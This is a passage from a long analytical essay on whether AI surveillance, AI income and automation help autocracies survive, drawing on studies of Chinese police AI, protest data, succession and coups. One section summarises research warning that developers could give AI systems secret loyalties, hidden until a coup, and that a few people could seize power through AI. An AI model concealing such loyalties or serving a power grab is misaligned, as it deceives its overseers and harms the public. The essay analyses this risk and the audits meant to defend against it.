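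The data on unrest are another weakness. Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands, such as for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, so a surge of 18 is far more than most places ever see, and a small number of prefectures probably have a large influence on the results. The events also come from news reports, which China censors. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have mostly left reports of local unrest alone, that counts from Radio Free Asia are very similar, and that the results hold for protests, demands and threats separately. This eases the concern about censorship that is the same everywhere, but AI would still reduce reports of unrest by more than it reduced unrest if police who can identify protesters can also identify the people who film them and send the footage to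 journalists.

The test also shows only that AI softens surges in unrest, not that it reduces unrest overall. In quarters with average weather, prefectures that had accumulated more police AI had almost as much unrest as before, and those with more AI and cameras together had about five more events. This is probably because police buy equipment where trouble is growing, which is the problem the weather test was designed to avoid. The estimates therefore don't show how much AI reduced China's total unrest. The researchers caution that they do not regard AI as the main source of China's political stability, though they add "(yet)".

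The effect on a regime's lifespan could be modest even if the larger estimate is right. Protests brought down ten of the 44 autocracies that Frantz and Wright counted as falling between 2000 and 2017. If protest accounts for the same share of the average 5% yearly risk of breakdown, and AI halved that part of the risk, the total would fall to about 4.4% and the expected lifespan would rise from 20 years to about 23. If AI prevented such uprisings altogether, it would rise to about 26. These figures assume that AI works as well against a national uprising as against a local dispute. The Chinese data provide no evidence on this, because China had no national uprising in those years, and police who can visit 50 known organisers at home may be unable to do much about half a million protesters they don't know.

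### The companies gain too

In the second part of *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues studied companies that sold AI to the police, starting with each company's first police contract in a place that had recently had more unrest than usual. Over the next two years, these companies registered about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half were for commercial customers, such as shops, which suggests that police work did not crowd out other business. Police contracts can provide money and huge numbers of images, which companies can use to improve the products they sell to all their customers.

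Because any government contract might help a company, the researchers compared these companies with others whose first contract, in places with similar levels of unrest, came from a government body other than the police. The companies with police contracts still produced roughly eight to ten more products. The difference shrinks to four products, and could be due to chance, after adjusting for the size of the company and the contract. But that adjustment may be too strict, since large contracts are one way police demand helps companies. Companies with police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, from a very low base.

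If the finding is right, money that an autocracy spends on control also helps an industry grow. This differs from the usual view that repression only costs money and that fear of expropriation discourages inventors. Martin Beraja told MIT News, in *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*, that autocratic institutions may develop alongside growth. Exports of the equipment could also help other autocrats, who can buy it without developing it themselves.

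The gain may be smaller than the number of products suggests. The researchers describe most of the products as small inventions. They also studied only companies that make facial recognition, so they cannot say whether those companies drew engineers and investment away from other fields. Police demand may not last, because a city that already has a working system has less reason to order another.

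### Cameras move protests, and software may prevent them

A 2026 conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, uses a much larger record, covering 136,330 protests. It maps the cameras that software found in 8.2 million street-view photographs taken at 577,637 places in China, and combines this map with records of which cities had bought facial recognition.

Surveillance could prevent protests in two ways. Visible cameras could deter people who know they may be watched. Facial recognition could let police identify organisers and act before a protest grows, whether or not the organisers feel watched. The second seems to matter more. Cities with facial recognition had considerably fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored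 spots, but there are signs that some moved 200 to 400 metres away. Protests that move such a short distance still trouble the same officials, so cameras alone help the government very little.

The newer paper agrees with Beraja and colleagues that cameras did little without software, and the agreement is useful because the two teams measured cameras and unrest differently. Its city results are associations, however, and a city that buys facial recognition may also be tightening control in other ways, such as hiring more informants or censoring more posts. Its evidence is stronger on what cameras do within a few hundred metres than on what software does across a city, which matters more for a regime.

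### Supervising the people on patrol

People have to act on what the software finds, and much of that work falls to grid managers (also called grid workers), who each look after a "grid" of 100 to 300 households. They check on residents, settle disputes and report problems. According to *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* (2023), the Chinese government's plans would require up to 1.4 million of them, or about one for every thousand people. The Stasi had far more staff relative to population, with one employee for every 160 people. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, also describe a system that merges digital technology with neighbourhood organisations.

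China's grid workers, who patrol and respond to reported risks, are poorly paid for a dull and sometimes risky job. They have reasons to skip it, and until recently their superiors could not easily tell when they did. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, argues that China has found a solution in monitoring the workers through their phones, according to *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*, a summary from the university's Population Studies and Training Center. Grid workers must carry smartphones that track their movements, and upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. Some cities also use body cameras and AI platforms that check whether workers respond to reported risks. Superiors can use this information to reward or punish them.

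Zhang calls this a "two-layer panopticon", with one layer aimed at the public and the other at the state's staff. Using 51,611 government contracts, his team found that protests fell in cities that adopted digital monitoring of grid workers. Each layer seems able to reduce protest without the other. Monitoring staff is cheaper than monitoring a whole population and annoys fewer people, since most citizens will not object if the government checks that its employees are working.

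This partly answers the sceptics' worry that local staff mislead their superiors. A map of a worker's route is hard to fake, but it does not show whether she learned anything. A worker judged by patrols and photographs can walk the route, take the pictures and avoid the family most likely to confront her. Such tracking also does little to stop a county leader who has all the reports from choosing which to send upward. The contracts show only what a city bought, and cities that invest in supervision may also be improving their staff in other ways.

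The results suggest that AI has not made human staff redundant. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, a researcher who did fieldwork in Shaanxi province in 2023 describes how local governments still recruit people with red armbands to work alongside the cameras, and calls these agents a direct extension of the state within communities. A camera can record a crowd outside a government office, but it cannot persuade people to go home or find out who owes them money.

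### What people accept, and what they get used to

Surveillance could also create the resentment it is supposed to detect. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,133 people in China in spring 2023. Everyone read that digital surveillance helps fight crime and control epidemics. A random subset also read that the state uses it to monitor citizens, to suppress people it regards as threats, or both. The examples came from Chinese state media and included officials using health codes to stop people from withdrawing their savings. Participants then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

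| Type of surveillance | Average rating | Fall in rating after reading about both monitoring and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | 0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| Tracking a phone's location | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases on a phone | 2.2 | 0.22 |

People were comfortable with cameras but much less comfortable with the state analysing their phone use, which on average they opposed, judging by the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Learning about the political uses of these measures reduced support for all of them, especially phone analysis. Learning about suppression had more effect than learning about monitoring, perhaps because people already expected monitoring.

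The police prefer the opposite. In 2022, officers in a southern Chinese city told Chen and Zhan that phone location data was their favourite tool because it is accurate and they can get it with the city's permission. They need the province's approval to read messages on WeChat, China's main messaging app. The police could therefore annoy many people by using location data openly, but most people never find out. Guo and Kostka point out in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that states largely conceal digital control and use propaganda to make the rest seem normal.

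The experiments do not show that people would resist. The declines in the table are small on a scale three points wide, and support for cameras stayed high even among people who had just read about abuses. Choosing "oppose" in an anonymous survey also involves no risk, unlike resisting. But some participants may have hidden their views, so real opposition could be greater. Most participants were under 40 and used the internet heavily, so they were more familiar with surveillance than older villagers are.

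People also get used to being watched, which weakens the effect of surveillance as well as resentment of it. In their other study, Chen and Zhan used two pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with two national social surveys. They found that new surveillance made people follow everyday rules more closely, but only for a time, and that strengthening it later did not restore the effect.

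Following everyday rules is different from staying away from a protest, and the punishment for protesting is much more severe. Still, the finding suggests that effects measured soon after a system arrives may not last. If surveillance works mainly by frightening people, its effect on protest should also fade. If it works mainly by helping police find organisers, the effect could last longer, at least until organisers learn to avoid surveillance, as they may have done in Xu's counties. The data in *AI-tocracy* cover only the first few years of police AI, so they cannot show whether the effect lasted or faded.

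### Protests since 2022

China still has many protests. The China Dissent Monitor, run by the US organisation Freedom House, collects reports of protests and other dissent from the news, civil society groups and Chinese social media. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk reports that the monitor recorded 948 events between July and September 2026, and 16,845 since June 2022, or about 11 a day. Workers led 44% of the events in those three months, homeowners 27% and rural residents 9%. On 21 October, nine construction workers in the city of Shantou climbed to the top of an apartment block to demand their unpaid wages.

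The total for the quarter was 33% lower than a year earlier, when it was about 1,400. Freedom House attributes the fall to tighter censorship and says it may not reflect what is happening, though successful AI monitoring could also produce such a fall. In February 2026 China's internet regulator ordered platforms to remove content that stirs up negative emotions. The monitor's researchers found that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then dropped noticeably. Protest counts based on social media fall whether people stop protesting or censors delete the videos.

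Hiding a protest prevents some of the danger to the regime, because a protest that nobody outside the neighbourhood hears about cannot inspire one in the next city. But the protesting workers are still on the roof, and the government still has to pay them or remove them.

Before the recent fall, some kinds of protest had grown quickly despite surveillance. Newtalk reports that protests over land seizures and forced relocation increased about fivefold between 2023 and 2025 and occurred in all 31 regions the monitor covers. Local governments rely on income from selling land, which gives them a reason to keep seizing it. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* (2026) links the broader growth in protest to a sluggish economy and to grievances such as unpaid wages and unfinished housing. It also reports new government directives to strengthen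 surveillance in residential communities.

The counts cannot show whether AI monitoring prevents protests, because nobody knows how many China would have had without it, but they do suggest that its effect is limited. Facial recognition frightens people who want to stay anonymous, such as someone organising an underground network. Builders owed six months' pay and homeowners whose flats were never finished want the authorities to know who they are, because they have to identify themselves to get their money. Protesters like these make up most of the monitor's record, and few of them are trying to change the system of government. AI may therefore do most to prevent the rarer protests that a regime fears most, without making much difference to the total.

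### Police and language models

All the measured effects so far come from cameras, phones and facial recognition. Once police have identified someone with facial recognition, a language model could read and summarise what that person has written and compare it with thousands of other files. It could also go through the reports that grid workers send in, which few officials have time to read.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese security agencies or their contractors are trying this. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, based in China and aligned with the Chinese government, that had been misusing Anthropic's Claude models since December 2025. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) links this operation and Hong Kong's plan for an AI "City Brain" to a wider concern about AI surveillance of people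 the authorities consider politically sensitive. Police are also buying equipment that AI could make more useful. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) describes research by the campaign group Tibet Watch, based on police tenders, that found fleets of drones across Tibet for "stability maintenance", especially in areas prone to protest.

These reports show what the agencies are buying and trying, but they do not estimate the effect on protest. The earlier findings give some reason to expect an effect. Facial recognition worked best when police also had the cameras to supply it with data, and Chinese police already hold more text, from phone records to neighbourhood reports, than people can read. But a model that reads private messages is the kind of surveillance that people in Chen and Zhan's experiments liked least, and people who know about it will write less.

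Researchers could repeat the weather test for language models, since Chinese cities will buy them at different times and often publish the contracts. But they would need a reliable count of protests, which is getting harder to obtain. The models that help police find organisers can also help censors find and delete the videos outsiders use to count protests.

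## Coups, succession and control of the AI systems

Monitoring the public protects a ruler against protest, but autocrats have more often lost power to people who worked for them. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted how autocratic rulers left office between 1946 and 2008. According to Kokkonen and Sundell's *Delivering Stability* (2014), most left unconstitutionally, meaning that they neither died naturally nor left by a route the rules provided, such as an election or inheritance. Svolik could establish the cause of 303 unconstitutional exits. Insiders, meaning members of the government, the army or the security services, brought about 205 of these, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32 rulers, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

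Dictatorships had 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2014, and about half (236) succeeded, according to Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020).

The risk that insiders will overthrow a ruler has fallen since the Cold War, and it falls further the longer the ruler stays in power. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) extended Svolik's data to 2019. Excluding monarchies, among rulers since 1992 who had held power for at least 20 years, 31% died in office, revolts removed 24% and coups removed only 10%. But insiders also influence revolts, which rarely succeed until the security forces refuse to protect the ruler.

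AI that monitors officers and officials should help a new ruler most. An established ruler is more likely to die in office, and the regime then has to survive his death.

### Choosing an heir

If an autocrat names no heir, his allies cannot be sure that anyone will reward them after he dies, and some may try to seize power before then. Naming an heir reassures them, but it also gives the heir a motive and often the means to take over early.

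Kokkonen and Sundell studied how rulers handled succession, using records of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. In some states the eldest son inherited (primogeniture), in others the ruler's brother did (agnatic seniority), and in others the elite elected the monarch, usually from the royal family.

| Succession rule | Monarchs whom domestic rivals killed or forced out | Average reign | Yearly risk this implies |
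|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7% |
| Election | 49% | 12.4 years | 4% |
| Agnatic seniority | 57% | 9.1 years | 6% |

An eldest son has less reason than a king's brother to seize the throne, because he can usually expect to outlive the king by longer. Successors under primogeniture were on average 22 years younger than the monarch, compared with about ten years under agnatic seniority, where the throne usually passes to a brother. Kings strong enough to impose primogeniture may have been safer under any succession rule, but when Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself over time, the risk of being deposed was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture.

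Few modern autocracies can copy this, since hereditary succession is now very rare. Meng argues that a constitution can serve a similar purpose if it names a successor who has real power. When Guinea's president Sekou Toure died in 1984, the constitution had no clear succession procedure, and the army seized power and dissolved the ruling party. Tanzania's constitution names the vice president as successor, and the same party has governed since independence. In *Winning the Game of Thrones*, Meng (2021) finds that African autocracies that name the vice president as successor are more likely to hand over power peacefully. *Countering Coups* also finds that succession rules protect dictators from coup attempts, because ambitious insiders gain more by waiting. However, in the formal model of *Last Step to the Throne*, a fixed order of succession can make conflict more likely, because the ruler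 cannot replace an heir who has become too strong.

AI could discourage rulers from sharing power. In Meng's theory, rulers accept limits on their power when other members of the elite are strong enough to threaten them. Wescott (2021), reviewing Meng's book, explains that leaders with oil income count as strong and can rule without these limits. A ruler with AI income and an AI police force would have even less need to share power. He might be secure for decades but leave nobody able to take over.

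A ruler's death does not necessarily end the regime. *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor in Good Authority, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After the first year, about 3% of the regimes fell each year, which is below the average for autocracies. These regimes were probably more stable than most to begin with, since their rulers had survived long enough to die in office. When the leader died, 22% of highly personalised regimes collapsed, compared with 6% of those with strong institutions.

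These figures put a limit on how long AI could keep a regime in power. Suppose AI removed every danger except succession, and a ruler died every 25 years. With a 6% risk of collapse at each death, a regime would have an even chance of lasting about 280 years. With a 22% risk, that would fall to about 70 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the risk at each succession would have to be below 2%.

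A ruler could try to program the drones and police systems to obey his heir as soon as he died. His allies would then know whom to follow. But the heir could take power once the ruler died without winning over any generals, so the arrangement would be safest for the ruler if the heir were young enough to wait.

### How AI could protect a ruler from insiders

Dictators often appoint loyal people over able ones, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup. As a result, the state governs badly. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, draws on an article written with the security expert Bruce Schneier to describe two ways AI might let dictators avoid this choice. It could watch subordinates more closely, for instance by flagging a change in an official's spending or meetings, or it could replace them. Gunitsky compares the idea to a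 Stanisław Lem fable in which a paranoid king merges himself with his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, but his own dreams plot against him when he falls asleep.

Coup plotters are much easier to find than protest organisers, because the state has far fewer people to search. The detector from the invented city catches 95% of opponents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If it watched 5,000 senior officers and officials, 20 of whom were plotting, it would flag 19 plotters and about 50 innocent people. More than a quarter of the flags would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the city. But wrongly accusing a general is more dangerous than wrongly accusing a shopkeeper, because a general who expects arrest may attempt a coup first.

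Monitoring could also end quieter kinds of disobedience. Nagawa (2026) warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that autocrats with AI surveillance will root out officials who delay orders, leak documents or refuse to cooperate. But officials have some say over whether such systems run. China's Zero Trust system cross-checked official databases for signs of corruption, and the South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that it had caught more than 8,700 government employees. Some local governments that had tried it then switched it off.

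Replacing soldiers with armed machines would remove a more immediate danger, mutiny, because machines would not resent the front line or their commander's orders. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital, Niamey, mutinied against the ruling general, Abdourahamane Tiani. They were young men from the front line against jihadist groups, not members of the high command (allAfrica, *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*, 2026). The presidential guard pushed them back from the palace and, with Russian help, retook the air base they had seized (Ehigiator, *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, 2026). Tiani commanded the presidential guard when it overthrew Niger's elected president in 2023.

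AI income could also strengthen a ruler against rivals, as Wright, Frantz and Geddes found oil income did. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) argues that a new source of wealth lets a leader recruit allies who owe their position to him, which weakens the old elite. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state promotes AI companies that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire thinks no one yet knows how much this has changed Xi's position.

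### A larger prize and new insiders

More income also makes power more worth seizing. Suppose that a successful plotter would gain control of income *V*, that staying loyal brings him *w*, and that a failed plot costs him *P*. If the plot has a chance *s* of success, it pays to go ahead when

*s* > (*w* + *P*)/(*V* + *P*).

If the prize *V* is 10, an ally's pay *w* is 1 and the punishment *P* is 5, a plot needs a better than 40% chance of success to be worth joining. If AI doubles the ruler's income and he doubles his allies' pay, the threshold drops to 28%, because the prize has grown and the punishment has not. To bring it back to 40%, he would have to pay each important ally five times the original amount.

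Monitoring can make up for this by lowering the chance that a plot succeeds, but not for every plotter. An army officer has to hide from the system, while the head of the security agency that runs it can hide a plot within it and use it to watch the ruler's loyalists. The table gives an invented chance of success for each.

| Situation | Chance a plot needs | Army officer's chance | Security chief's chance | Who gains by plotting |
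|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40% | 35% | 35% | Neither |
| AI income only | 28% | 35% | 35% | Both |
| AI income and monitoring | 28% | 15% | 45% | The security chief |

In this example, AI reduces the number of people who could overthrow the ruler but makes one of them, the security chief, much more dangerous. The ruler could respond by paying the chief far more or replacing him often. With frequent replacement, each chief would have less time to build a following but would also know the system less well.

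Autocrats have traditionally set one force to watch another, and they could give the army, the police and the party separate AI systems. But AI finds plots partly by combining records, so a system with a third of the records would miss more plots. Giving all three bodies every record would avoid that problem but triple the number of places where someone could misuse the records. A ruler could have one AI system audit the others, but would then have to trust whoever maintained the auditor, since few rulers could check its code themselves.

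Technology companies also have leverage over the ruler if only their engineers can keep the systems working. A company that owes its fortune to the ruler has good reason to support him until it fears that he will seize the business or is about to lose power.

Autocracies that cannot build such systems will buy them abroad. *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) describes a market that authoritarian states are creating among themselves. The buyer may depend on the supplier for updates and repairs, and may be unable to tell whether the supplier can still read its data or switch the system off. A foreign supplier is unlikely to want to govern the country itself, but it could demand a lot in return for its help in a crisis, or offer the same help to a rival. Russia's soldiers already give it some of this leverage over Niger's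 junta.

### Khrushchev in 1964 and Kazakhstan in 2022

The Soviet Union watched its people and officials closely, yet Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues twice tried to remove him as its leader. He survived the first attempt, in 1957, with the support of the army and the head of the KGB, the security agency. In 1964 a different KGB head, Vladimir Semichastny, joined the plotters, and Khrushchev lost power. Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that a former bodyguard had warned the family about the plot. The warning came from outside the KGB, and Khrushchev did not take it seriously enough.

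The surveillance apparatus was no weaker at the second attempt than at the first, but its chief had changed sides, so it no longer informed the ruler about the people who most threatened him. It probably still helped the regime, because the public stayed quiet during the handover and the Communist Party ruled for another 27 years.

Kazakhstan had both oil income and a powerful intelligence agency. Nursultan Nazarbayev gave up the presidency in 2019 after 29 years but kept control of the Security Council, and Kassym-Jomart Tokayev became president. In January 2022 a rise in fuel prices set off protests across the country. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe how Tokayev used the crisis to force Nazarbayev off the council and arrest his allies, including the intelligence chief, Karim Massimov. A court later sentenced Massimov to 18 years in prison for treason after a closed trial, so outsiders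 cannot judge how much of a plot there was.

Massimov ran the intelligence agency but still lost to Tokayev, who had the presidency and the help of troops from a Russian-led alliance. The elite hurried to declare their loyalty to Tokayev once he seemed to be winning. This counts against the idea that whoever runs the surveillance system will win. But in 2022 officers and officials could still choose a side. If machines did most of the policing and fighting, that choice would matter less and control of the machines would matter more.

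### Coups carried out with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could reduce the number of people needed to seize power. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers who obey the plotters and officials who keep the state running afterwards. If AI could do their work, a handful of people might be enough. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems could be loyal to one leader instead of to the law, that developers could give a system a secret loyalty that it would hide until the coup, and that a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI.

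They recommend that governments and companies forbid AI that serves one person's bid for power, have outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems. An autocrat would find this advice hard to follow, because he wants AI that is loyal to him and has reason to distrust the outside experts who could find a hidden loyalty.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and no army depends on AI to the extent the argument requires. The argument is a warning about future systems, and it assumes that AI will be able to replace soldiers and officials before governments learn how to check whose orders it follows.

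Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the danger applies to established democracies too. An elected leader who commanded AI forces would not have to persuade officers to break the law, and the head of an AI company might not need to hold office. A democracy ends when somebody seizes power this way, but if a security chief replaces a dictator, the system of rule may continue under a new leader, as the Soviet one did after 1964.

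## Do wealth and AI help democracies as much?

AI could make autocracies last longer than they do now without making them outlast democracies. Democracies would also have AI income and AI monitoring, and rich democracies have been the most durable regimes on record. Showing that AI favours autocracy would require evidence that it helps autocrats keep power more than it helps democracies survive.

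### Rich democracies rarely fall

In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) asked whether economic development creates democracies or only helps existing ones survive. They followed 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that got at least half of their income from oil. The table combines their figures into wider bands. Income is in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices. On this scale the United States had about $18,000 per person in 1990.

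| Income per person | Yearly chance that a democracy fell | Yearly chance that a dictatorship became a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| $4,001–6,000 | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Above $6,000 | 0.1% | 4.8% |

At the risk in the top row, a democracy would last eight years on average. In the bottom row, only one democracy fell in 740 years of democratic rule. That was Argentina, where income had reached $6,055 in 1975, and no richer democracy fell during the period. The other 32 rich democracies lasted a combined 736 years.

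The $6,055 threshold proves little by itself, because Przeworski and Limongi set it at the income of the richest democracy to fall. Democracies above it went a combined 736 years without a collapse, which is more convincing. If their yearly risk had been 0.4%, they would have had only about a one in twenty chance of doing so. Their true risk was therefore probably lower, which implies an expected lifespan of more than 250 years. But many of them were allies, so some of their safety may have come from each other rather than from their wealth.

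Rich democracies also survived economic crises. They had a combined 252 years of falling incomes, and none collapsed. Democracies with incomes under $2,000 had 107 such years, and 12 collapsed afterward.

The last column of the table counts only changes to democracy, so it leaves out dictatorships that were replaced by other dictatorships. It also has little data at high incomes, with only 62 years of dictatorship above $6,000. Singapore's government was still in power in 1990, when income per person was almost $11,700.

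Przeworski and Limongi offer a tentative explanation for why wealth protects democracy. In their account, groups in a country can either accept election results and each get a share of national income, or fight to set up a dictatorship that takes all of it. Fighting destroys factories and roads. It is less worthwhile in a rich country because people already live well on their share, so taking the rest would improve their lives less, and because the economy would take longer to recover. AI could weaken this protection if it let the winner seize a working economy almost undamaged and run it without the losers' help.

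### Does the income do the protecting?

Rich democracies may be durable for some reason other than their wealth. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) argues that some countries became both rich and democratic because of their history centuries ago, such as how Europeans colonised them. Like Haber and Menaldo in their work on oil, Acemoglu and his colleagues therefore compared each country with itself over time, from 1960 to 2000.

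"Income and Democracy" scored democracy from 0 to 1, a scale on which the United States and Colombia were 0.5 apart. When it compared different countries, 10% more income went with a democracy score about 0.007 higher five years later. When it compared each country only with itself over time, the estimate fell to 0.001, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It also used past savings rates and the growth of a country's trading partners to look for changes in income that had nothing to do with politics, and neither test showed that extra income made countries more democratic. A comparison covering the whole twentieth century found the same.

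The estimate of 0.001 has a margin of error from about −0.006 to 0.008, so it does not rule out the estimate of 0.007 from the comparison between countries. A second method, which makes fuller use of each country's earlier scores, gives a negative estimate and does rule out 0.007.

In follow-up work, Acemoglu and colleagues also report that income has no effect on transitions to or from democracy, which contradicts Przeworski and Limongi. Part of the conflict comes from a limit of comparing countries with their own past, which also affected the oil studies. Sweden, for example, was rich and democratic throughout the period, so we learn almost nothing about the effect of income by comparing it with its own past. Comparing Sweden with poorer countries uses its long record of stability, but cannot show whether wealth or history produced that stability.

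In predicting AI's effects, the disagreement matters most for poor democracies. If wealth itself protects democracy, AI growth could make democracy much safer in a country like Malawi. If history explains why rich democracies last, a sudden rise in income would leave Malawi's institutions about as weak as before. Sweden's democracy would probably be safe in either case.

The effects of growth may also change over time. Treisman (2015), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, finds that development brings more democratic government, but mostly after 10 to 20 years. In the short run, faster growth helps a dictator stay in office, and the move to democracy tends to come only after he leaves.

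Treisman attributes this to which leaders stay in power. A dictator who wants reform usually either democratises or loses power quickly, so long-serving dictators are rarely reformers. When one leaves, a reformer gets a chance in a country that years of growth have changed. If this also holds for AI growth, a rich autocracy could look secure for two decades and then change soon after its ruler died. Researchers whose data ended before his death would conclude that growth had strengthened the regime.

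### Wages and windfalls

Przeworski and Limongi summarise the usual account of why years of growth prepare a country for democracy, although they doubt that it explains much. As an economy develops, employers need workers who cooperate willingly and know things their bosses do not. New groups organise, and a government can no longer run the country by giving orders. These changes depend on people earning the income themselves, whereas oil makes a country richer without changing how most people work.

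The evidence on windfalls looks different from the evidence on national income in general. Oil seems to protect some autocracies against rivals, while Caselli and Tesei found that resource windfalls have no effect on democracies. If AI income behaves like a windfall, it could help autocracies without helping democracies. This is one of the better reasons to expect AI to favour autocracy, but the argument depends on how people earn a living.

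AI income would resemble ordinary earnings if AI made nurses, builders and accountants more productive and their pay rose, but a windfall if AI did their jobs and the proceeds went to whoever owned the computers. At present it is closer to ordinary earnings, because people still do most of the work. Two decades of windfall growth would do less to prepare a country for democracy than the same growth in earnings because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the government would not need educated workers.

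A windfall would also help a democracy less than the rise in average income suggests. Suppose ten people each earn 10. AI doubles their total income to 200, but one of them owns the AI and the other nine see their wages halved. Average income has risen from 10 to 20, which would move a country to a row of Przeworski and Limongi's table where democracies are safer. Yet nine people are poorer, and the tenth, who now earns 155, has far more to lose from an election.

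In a democracy, unlike in an autocracy, the nine can vote for a tax. Under Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the franchise, this power makes the promise to share believable. But the owner has more reason to prevent the vote, and more money to do it with. Whether AI wealth strengthens a democracy would then depend on whether the tax passes before the owner gains enough influence to block it.

Przeworski and Limongi's method makes the comparison between regimes more precise. If dictatorships become democracies at a steady yearly rate *a*, and democracies fall at a steady yearly rate *d*, the share of countries that are democracies eventually settles at *a*/(*a* + *d*). In their data, *a* was 5.7% and *d* was 0.23% above $5,000 per person. The other rows of the table below are invented.

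| | Dictatorships becoming democracies, per year | Democracies falling, per year | Eventual share of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries, 1950–1990 | 5.7% | 0.23% | 96% |
| Dictatorships five times as durable | 1.14% | 0.23% | 83% |
| Democracies also five times as fragile | 1.14% | 1.15% | 50% |

Even if AI made rich dictatorships five times as durable, 83% of rich countries would eventually be democracies, provided democracies stayed as safe as they were. It would take about 50 years for the share to move halfway to that level. For most rich countries to be autocracies in the long run, AI would also have to make democracies more fragile.

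### Digital repression and the lifespan of autocracies

Digital monitoring and censorship spread widely after 2000, so researchers can check whether the autocracies that used them most lasted longer. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) built an index from country experts' ratings of six things: how much a government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, filters and shuts down the internet, and replaces popular platforms with its own. They matched the index to the 41 autocratic regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017, excluding those that foreign armies removed.

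Autocracies with more digital repression were less likely to fall. A regime one point higher on the index (slightly more than one standard deviation) had a yearly risk of breakdown about 1.3 percentage points lower. For a regime at the average risk of 3.8%, that difference would lower the risk to 2.5% and raise the expected lifespan from about 26 years to 40. That is a bigger gain than oil gave the autocracy in the earlier example.

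The result is fragile, however, because two other standard methods did not give a statistically significant effect. When Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero, so regimes that increased their digital repression did not become measurably safer.

Capable regimes may build better censorship and also last longer for other reasons, which would explain why the comparison between regimes shows a benefit and the comparison over time does not. A real effect may also be too hard to detect, because each regime falls only once and there are only 41 collapses.

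The evidence on protest is firmer. When a regime's digital repression rose by one point, its chance of facing a protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58%. In Cambodia, the government temporarily blocked Facebook and closed internet cafés in one province during protests over the 2013 election, then set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. The country had 36 protests in 2014 and one in 2017. The government also used force against the protesters, so the decline cannot be attributed to censorship alone.

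Frantz and colleagues find that digital repression goes together with more torture and political killing. A likely reason is that it helps the police identify whom to go after. In Egypt, a campaign of hacking dissidents' phones that began in 2016 led to the arrest of at least 33 opposition figures. This evidence counts against the hope that closer monitoring will let autocrats do without violence.

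These findings cover the years before police had today's AI. The index also gives high scores for crude measures such as cutting off the internet, which require little technology and give the government no information about its citizens. A regime that relied on AI to find opponents might gain more than these figures suggest, or less if it trusted faulty results.

### What elected governments do with the same tools

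Frantz and colleagues find that democracies are nearly as able to control the internet as autocracies are, but use much less of that ability. Dictatorships repress more than their technical ability would suggest, because shutting down a network is easy. However, digital repression rose in both kinds of regime between 2000 and 2018.

This pattern fits the view that AI reinforces the kind of government a country already has. A government that answers to courts, journalists and voters would use AI mainly to run its services, while one that fears its people would use it to watch them. On this view, AI would make democracies and autocracies more different from each other but would move few countries from one group to the other.

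Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. They argue that the political effects of AI depend on a country's institutions, its civil society and how it adopts the technology. Their main example is China, where protests continue despite heavy surveillance.

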